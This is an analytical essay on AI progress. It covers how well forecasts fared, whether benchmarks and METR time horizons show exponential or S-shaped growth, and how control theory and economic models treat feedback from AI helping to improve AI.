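In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

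| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
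| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize importance | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about both benchmarks and still guessed far too low. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His forecast for task length, six hours by the end of 2026, seemed on track. Even *AI 2027*, which describes an especially fast takeoff, forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd judged that events overall had moved at 70–90%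 of the scenario's speed.

Most forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on employment and economic output. Todd may have overestimated the leading companies' revenue, since his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the new pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%.

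Todd's forecast for FrontierMath shows that knowing the ceiling isn't enough to predict the timing. No score can exceed 100%, and if scores follow a logistic curve, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubles at regular intervals. Todd expected scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which implies a doubling about every eight months. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the ratio doubled about every two months, roughly four times as fast as he expected.

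Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was too low for OSWorld, a test of computer use, where forecasters predicted 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. It missed by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

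Todd's results are good evidence that people were too quick to expect a return to slower progress. They are weaker evidence about the future than the same number of independent failures would be, because many of the forecasts failed for the same reason, that the faster pace unexpectedly persisted after 2024. If that pace ends, forecasters who have learned from these mistakes to extrapolate it could all overestimate progress at once.

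## Does measured AI progress show a bend?

The forecasters Benjamin Todd scored mostly expected AI to slow down sooner than it did. But a slowdown can be hard to recognize in the data, because many AI scores level off even if ability keeps improving at a steady pace.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, so scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose an AI starts with 1% of the tasks right, and its ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubles every three months. It scores 14% after a year, 72% after two years, 97.6% after three and 99.8% after four. The yearly gains are 13, 58, 26 and 2 percentage points, so the scores follow an S-curve even though the ratio grew by the same factor every year. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the benchmark is too easy to show whether models are still improving.

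### Why the shape depends on the scale

Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has hit a wall, requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this to temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same amount hotter. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every available measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it.

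The shape of measured progress can depend on the scale used. Chess engines, for example, improve linearly in Elo points but exponentially in the odds of winning. Ord adds that progress could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

Whether a curve has an inflection point can also depend on the scale. On a linear scale, a logistic curve gets steeper until it reaches half its ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, its slope is the percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K), which falls from the start, so the curve has no inflection point. Two people using different scales could therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether progress has passed its fastest point.

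A sudden change of pace doesn't have this problem. If an AI's score suddenly starts to rise three times as fast on one scale, it does so on any other smooth scale too, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. So a sharp break in a trend is better evidence than a gentle curve.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an evaluation organization, tries to avoid the limit on percentage scores by measuring how long a task an AI can complete. Most of the dispute about S-curves in AI data concerns this measure.

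METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines each task's length as an average of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts every task several times.

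METR fits a curve to each AI's results. In a slightly rearranged form of the equation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a tenth as long as h. This curve is a sigmoid too, but it shows how one AI's success rate varies with task length, so it doesn't imply that AI progress over the years is S-shaped.

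As METR (2026) explains, the time horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace, not how long it can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

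In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
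| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days means a factor of about 17. The table shows acceleration on both sets of tasks. The difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks, not from a change in the AIs. With the new set, METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

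The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new estimates, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, often on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can increase spending on it much faster than their total budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

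### What an infinite time horizon would mean

In the AI Futures Project's model, time horizons eventually reach infinity. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Accuracy levels off just below 100% while the length of task grows tenfold each time, and at exactly 100% the length is infinite.

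Ord argues that an infinite horizon on METR's measure would mean that the AI could do tasks of the kind in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were. It could still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from a few examples, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would do much for an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures the length of tasks the AI can handle, and a feedback loop speeds up only if each round takes less time.

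One version of the measure has already come close to infinity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, proposes comparing AIs with METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. The horizon is then the task length up to which the AI is at least as reliable as the testers. If the AI's success rate falls no faster with task length than theirs does, it may never drop below theirs, which would make the horizon infinite. A follow-up post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 840,000 years. The figure is that large because the success curves for Claude and the testers had become almost parallel and so crossed only at a very long task length, not because Claude had become able to do 840,000 years of work.

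### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR bases its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length, so the step from three minutes to 30 should be as big as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

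They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. So an AI that can do the two-minute tasks is close to being able to do the 30-minute ones, and going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Future tasks could also include ranges of length over which difficulty barely rises. If month-long tasks turned out to be little harder for AIs than week-long ones, horizons would jump from a week to a month with only a small gain in ability. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept rising.

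This doesn't explain away the growth so far. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. On a logarithmic scale, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability better than they measure task length. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential trend.

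### The Wharton sigmoid

The best-known claim that the trend has already bent comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 models, each among the best when it came out, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes and found an inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had rejected logistic fits because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously.

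The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted their curve to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so measuring both in minutes favors the logistic curve. The logistic curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two, and the team tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

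A curve fitted to horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, depends almost entirely on the latest models. A 20% error is 34 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes, but only 48 seconds for a model with a horizon of four minutes. When the errors are squared, the first counts about 1,800 times as much as the second. A logistic curve with this inflection point, steep enough to match the models of late 2025, would put GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at well under a minute. METR's estimate at the time was about five minutes. This error barely affects a fit in minutes, but it is among the largest on a logarithmic scale.

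Another result shows that the errors partly reflect the fitting method. The team also tried a more flexible model made of two exponentials, one for an AI's basic ability and one for its reasoning. With the reasoning part set close to zero, this model becomes a single exponential, so it could have fitted as well as METR's curve. The team fitted it by a third method, using the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks, and its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve.

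### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a plateau. They think the basic ability of language models grew exponentially as companies used more data and bigger models, then began to level off because this became too expensive. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and kept overall progress going, but Ge and colleagues expect gains from reasoning to level off too.

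Their model multiplies the two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for AI models without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The model multiplies the two parts because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much better. When fitted to METR's data, the model has inflection points at November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

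The team proved a theorem about a simplified version with k technologies. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has its inflection point at x = 0. If the technologies reach their inflection points at regular intervals of length α, their product is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

By the theorem, if α is at least 2, f grows like e^(kx) before x = 0 and roughly like e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) between x = 0 and the last inflection point. After that point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

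To see what happens to the growth rate, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the percentage growth rate of f is

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket is close to 1 while its technology is new and close to 0 once it has leveled off, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that still have room to grow. The table shows this for three technologies with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

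| Time | Technologies before their inflection point | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

Every bracket shrinks over time, so in this version the doubling time can only get longer. But in METR's data the doubling time is shorter since 2024 than since 2019, so the theorem can't describe the whole period.

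Growth can speed up in the team's fitted model because of the 1 in its formula. While reasoning is close to zero, the bracket stays close to 1 and adds nothing to growth. As reasoning improves, it adds to the growth rate for a while and then stops. The model can therefore explain the faster pace after 2024 as the arrival of a new technology. Ge and colleagues conclude that extending the exponential amounts to predicting more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. That is a fair description of how the trend might continue, but breakthroughs have been common in AI, and the model can't predict whether another will come.

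The next table looks for signs of slowing in METR's more recent estimates, all from the enlarged task set.

| From | To | Growth in horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 3.5 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 60 minutes | 17-fold | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 (August 2025), 214 minutes | 3.6-fold | 89 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), 719 minutes | 3.4-fold | 104 days |

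In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction, so the growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 may be slightly understated.

The last doubling time is a little longer than the one before, but the measurements are far too noisy for this to count as a bend. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few tasks that METR had made public. Without the public tasks, METR puts its horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. If removing those tasks left GPT-5's horizon unchanged, the last doubling time would be about 180 days, and progress would seem to have returned to its pre-2025 pace. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at tasks of this type. An uncertainty of this size hardly affects a trend measured over several years, but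 over six months it can hide a slowdown or create the appearance of one.

### The models that came next

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the Wharton team's curve reaches on June 6, 2025. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before that date and xAI's Grok 4 nearly five weeks after it, and METR originally estimated their time horizons at 94 and 109 minutes. Half the ceiling was therefore about 100 minutes, so the ceiling was about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

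METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared: 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this one result didn't rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes. But the result shows how much the fit depended on the last few points. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the team's data, the horizon doubled in about eight months. Ending with Opus 4.5 instead gives a doubling time of about four and a half months.

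Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours is 3.6 times the ceiling. Part of the difference comes from the enlarged task set, which gave higher estimates for recent models. But raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase METR reported for any model, brings it to only a little over five hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is well above that even without the public tasks, at 7 hours 11 minutes.

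On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours, almost five times the fitted ceiling, are unreliable with its current tasks. The version Anthropic launched in April was probably stronger than the one METR tested. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post, used other test results to predict horizons for new Claude models. A later post on the same blog, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, gives the prediction for the launch version of Mythos as 40.3 hours, about 12 times the ceiling. METR cannot check this with its current tasks.

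The simple logistic curve failed within months. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives it first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". He describes the curve as Ge and colleagues' prediction of the likely future, but they claimed less than that. They said that they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

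Their two-part model held up longer because it stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then levels off. But both models were too low well before July. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about three hours in February 2026 and a little over five hours in July, while Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February. The team was right that the trend was a fragile basis for forecasts, but it underestimated progress, and they had warned of overestimates.

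The paper later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, and its title changed from a question to a denial, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". The abstract still says that the goal isn't a rigorous forecast, and still puts the inflection point in the past. It also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them. That is reasonable, and testing the fit on models released afterward would have been a good start.

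### The top of the ruler

METR's time horizons can't show whether AI progress slowed after May 2026. The longest task takes a person less than 30 hours, and the best models now complete most of the long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest.

For the strongest models, the measured horizon also depends on occasional failures at very easy tasks. METR's curve flattens to allow for these failures, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change improved its record. METR also probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that seem longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to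 60%.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the existing data on how long tasks take people required several researcher-years to collect and is still incomplete. The commenter expects the cost of new tasks to grow exponentially with their length. Work that takes a person more than 16 hours is also rarely self-contained, so longer tasks may be less like real work.

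### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids the need for ever longer tasks by combining many benchmarks into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but doesn't convert the result into human time. Each AI has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a constant a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The AI's expected score is

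1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

Epoch AI chooses the values that best match all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, an old model tested on an easy benchmark can be compared with the latest model, tested on a hard one, if a model released between them was tested on both. When models approach 100% on one benchmark, harder ones can still measure further improvement, so the index doesn't have to level off.

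Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 15 °C is not 50% hotter than 10 °C. The index can therefore show whether scores are rising faster than before, but not whether capability is growing exponentially.

The index rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, but both show almost the same trend. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a version of the index that Anthropic calculates with some of its own tests. Among the models compared, this version accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. A steady yearly gain in points therefore corresponds to a steady doubling time for the horizon. Because the two measures are so closely correlated, the index is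 only weak independent confirmation of METR's trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is much closer to real forecasting than the Wharton team's comparison, because each curve was tested on later data that hadn't been used to fit it.

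Progress sped up on all of the four measures except WeirdML. On the other three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This supports the Wharton team's view that reasoning was behind the recent gains, but shows no sign that those gains were running out. A break this sharp would also appear on any other smooth scale, so Lewis's objection largely doesn't apply to it.

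The test favored acceleration in one respect, because none of the eight curves levels off and only the fits that allow a break in the line could have shown a slowdown. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves did about equally well, so the data don't determine whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing.

The index also covers the months after METR's last measurement. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November 11 newsletter, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by November 2026, so the record was about five months ahead of that pace. Also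 in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

These scores are also evidence against the Wharton team's two-part model. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by the inflection point, and in the model, that point for reasoning is June 2026. If the index still tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, its rise should have slowed noticeably by November, but it did not.

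The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up by April mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use reinforcement learning directly. WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

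## What does control theory say about a system that improves itself?

AI test scores have risen faster since 2024, but the scores alone don't show how much of the speed-up comes from AI helping to improve AI and how much comes from companies spending more on chips and researchers. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, separates these two effects by following a single improvement around the feedback loop and comparing the further improvement it produces with the original one.

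### Loop gain

A howling loudspeaker is the most familiar example of runaway feedback. A microphone picks up a sound, an amplifier strengthens it, and a loudspeaker plays it into the room, where the microphone picks some of it up again. The loop gain, g, is the strength of the returning sound as a fraction of the original. If g is 0.5, a sound of strength 1 comes back as 0.5, then as 0.25, and so on. The total is

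1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

which is 2 if g is 0.5 and 10 if g is 0.9. If g is above 1, each return is louder than the last, and the sound grows until the amplifier can't deliver any more power.

The same sum applies to AI research. Suppose people make an improvement worth one unit, the better AI then contributes g further units, and so on. If g is below 1, the feedback multiplies what people do but can't replace it, so progress fades if they stop. When g is close to 1, small errors in measuring it matter a lot. An estimate of 0.9 that could be off by 0.1 in either direction covers outcomes from a fivefold multiplier to unlimited growth.

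A high multiplier also takes a long time to have its full effect. At a gain of 0.5, the total passes 90% of its final value after three trips round the loop. At 0.9, this takes 21 trips, or more than ten years if each trip takes six months.

How fast the howl builds up depends on the microphone's distance from the speaker as well as the gain. In Ord's example, the microphone is 30 metres away, so each trip takes about a tenth of a second. At a gain of 1.1, the sound doubles in roughly two thirds of a second. At three metres and the same gain, it doubles about ten times as fast.

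*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI helping to improve AI isn't enough to predict runaway growth. An AI that gets better at most tasks may not get better at the research tasks that hold development back.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into links and describe each by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%, the strength of the loop is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. They also add the direct effect that existing algorithms have on the search for new ones, which is negative if good ideas are running out quickly enough.

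The total is the feedback exponent, p. If p is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, whereas a microphone with a constant gain above 1 produces only exponential growth. Cunningham's team tentatively puts AI below this threshold. To reach it, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and the team's rough estimate is 9%.

### Saturation and regulation

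The howl stops getting louder because the amplifier saturates. As the amplifier approaches its maximum power, a stronger input adds less and less to the output, so the loop gain falls until it reaches 1 and the volume settles. That volume depends on the amplifier's maximum power rather than on a target someone chose, so a bigger amplifier would produce a louder howl.

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature by measuring it with a sensor and switching the heating on or off to keep it close to a target that someone has set. If the target is 20 °C, the room stays near 20 °C even if the boiler could make it far hotter. Malthus expected population growth to end in something like saturation, with famine as the limit, while von Foerster's "peoplo-stat" would have regulated it.

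AI development must saturate eventually, because chips, electricity and data are limited, but this doesn't tell us how high the limits are. Parts of the loop can saturate much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues mention kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. If AI were good at improving only parts like this, it would cause what they call a "growth spurt", which would end once the other parts limited overall progress.

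There is much less sign of regulation. A regulator would need a sensor, and AI companies don't publish most of the readings it would use. Cunningham and colleagues list some that companies could share, including how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what fraction of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much companies spend on computing power to run AI models for research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes better visibility into the automation of AI research its first policy priority. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is one such reading, but it covers only one company at one time.

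There is also no agreed target for how fast AI should improve, and no one has the power to hold every company to one. Even with a good sensor, control can fail if the response is too slow. If capability doubled every two months and governments needed six months to measure a change and act on it, capability would have grown eightfold by the time they acted.

### When one improvement leads to a bigger one

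Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop with three quantities. The first, the recursive gain a, is how strongly a small rise in AI capability would raise research productivity if all of the benefit got through the development pipeline. The second, χ, is the share of the benefit that does get through. Some is lost when AI-written code fails its tests, for example, or when a good idea never makes it into the next model. The third, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises.

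Capability, x, is on a logarithmic scale. It depends on how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, so equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in cost. With one symbol changed, the speed of progress is

dx/dt = B × f(x) × e^Φ

B is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) shrinks as the remaining improvements get harder, and Φ rises as more capable AI contributes more.

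To find the threshold, ignore delays for the moment and let x rise by 0.01. The feedback makes progress about χa percent faster, and the rising difficulty makes it about σ percent slower. If χ is 0.5, a is 3 and σ is 2, progress gains 1.5% and loses 2%, so the improvement leaves research slightly slower than before. If companies get better at using what AI produces and χ rises to 0.9, progress gains 2.7% and still loses 2%, so each improvement speeds up the next. The two effects cancel when

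R = χa/σ

equals 1. R plays the part of loop gain. Above 1, a small lead grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it shrinks.

R doesn't depend on the baseline B. Doubling B doubles the speed of progress both before and after the improvement, so the improvement changes that speed by the same percentage. A company can therefore advance rapidly with R below 1 if it spends heavily, or slowly with R above 1, so a steep capability curve is not evidence that R has passed 1.

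But B can still affect when R passes 1. Burtsev assumes that χ rises with capability, so faster research reaches the required capability sooner. More computing power could also change R directly, for instance by letting companies test more of the ideas that AI produces.

Because x is logarithmic, a rise in dx/dt means faster percentage growth. Without delays, R above 1 is therefore equivalent to a feedback exponent above 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related threshold.

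Several companies can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one company leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at its rival, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If both companies improve by one unit, each then gains another 1.1. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, an open group of developers gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in 20% less research effort. So measuring only one company's internal feedback could miss part of the total.

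### Five curves with the same ceiling

Burtsev simulates the model with present capability at 0 and the ceiling at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at 0.8. Research gets harder at a rate of σ = 2/(1 − x), so

R = aχ(1 − x)/2

The share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1, and improvements take six months to affect research. Only the recursive gain, a, differs between the scenarios. The table gives the simulated times in years from 2026 and the starting and highest values of R calculated from the formula.

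| Scenario | a | R at start | Highest R | AGI | ASI | AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

All five curves level off at the same height, but the time from AGI to superintelligence ranges from a little over five months to 72 years. Someone who knew only the ceiling couldn't predict how long the transition would take.

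Feedback also matters below the threshold of R = 1. In the smooth-scaling scenario, R stays far below 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, well before AGI, and the lead gained in that period lasts.

The times are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev says no direct measurements establish the recursive gain, how quickly χ rises or how sharply research gets harder. The two fastest scenarios start with R above 1, so they assume that amplification has already begun. The 24-year baseline comes from surveys in which experts put AGI at around 2050. Those experts may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case adding feedback counts that help twice. The ceiling is also an assumption, so the flattening of every curve is not evidence that real progress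 will flatten.

Any fixed ceiling eventually ends the amplification in this model, because σ becomes enormous and R falls towards zero as x approaches the ceiling. But the ceiling applies to one approach to AI, and a scientific breakthrough could raise it. In the weak scenario, R is 0.15 when capability reaches 0.9. If a new approach then doubled the ceiling to 2, R would rise to 1.65, and a second burst of growth could begin.

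### How delay limits speed

An improvement can't contribute to research until it is part of a working AI system. In Burtsev's model this takes a time τ, which limits how fast a lead can grow however much research a company does. With unlimited research effort, each cycle multiplies the lead by R. If the lead grows at an exponential rate λ, then e^(λτ) = R, so

λ = ln(R)/τ

For R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, this is about 0.81 a year, so the lead grows 2.25-fold a year and doubles in just over ten months.

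At ordinary research speeds it grows more slowly. At a pace where rising difficulty alone would shrink a lead at a rate of 1 a year, the model's equation gives a growth rate of 0.29 a year for the same R and τ. Ten times as much progress per year raises the growth rate to 0.68, and a hundred times raises it only to 0.80. Shortening the cycle to three months doubles the limit on the growth rate to 1.62.

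The limit applies to the effect of an extra improvement, as long as R and τ stay the same. It doesn't cap total capability, which may also be growing for other reasons. If AI shortened the development cycle, the limit would rise.

### What it takes to reach infinity

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a condition for infinite growth that can be applied without knowing the exact growth equation. If A never grows more slowly than kA^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than a hyperbola with the same k, p and starting value. This holds even if progress is irregular, as long as growth never falls below the bound. If growth never exceeds k(1 + A)^p, with p no higher than 1, A is finite at every date.

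The first result requires the bound to hold at every level of capability, so a ceiling at any level would prevent infinite growth. It also assumes that capability affects progress without delay.

Ord shows how much depends on the second assumption. Under the equation dA/dt = A², starting from 1, capability becomes infinite after a year. If each trip round the loop instead takes a year and adds A² to capability, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is far faster than exponential, but every value is finite, as it would be under any rule that adds a finite amount each year.

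During the fifth year, capability grows 1,807-fold, an average doubling time of 34 days, but each trip still takes a year. Shrinking doubling times, such as those in METR's data, therefore don't show that growth is heading for infinity.

To get there, the loop has to complete infinitely many trips in a finite time. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

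T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

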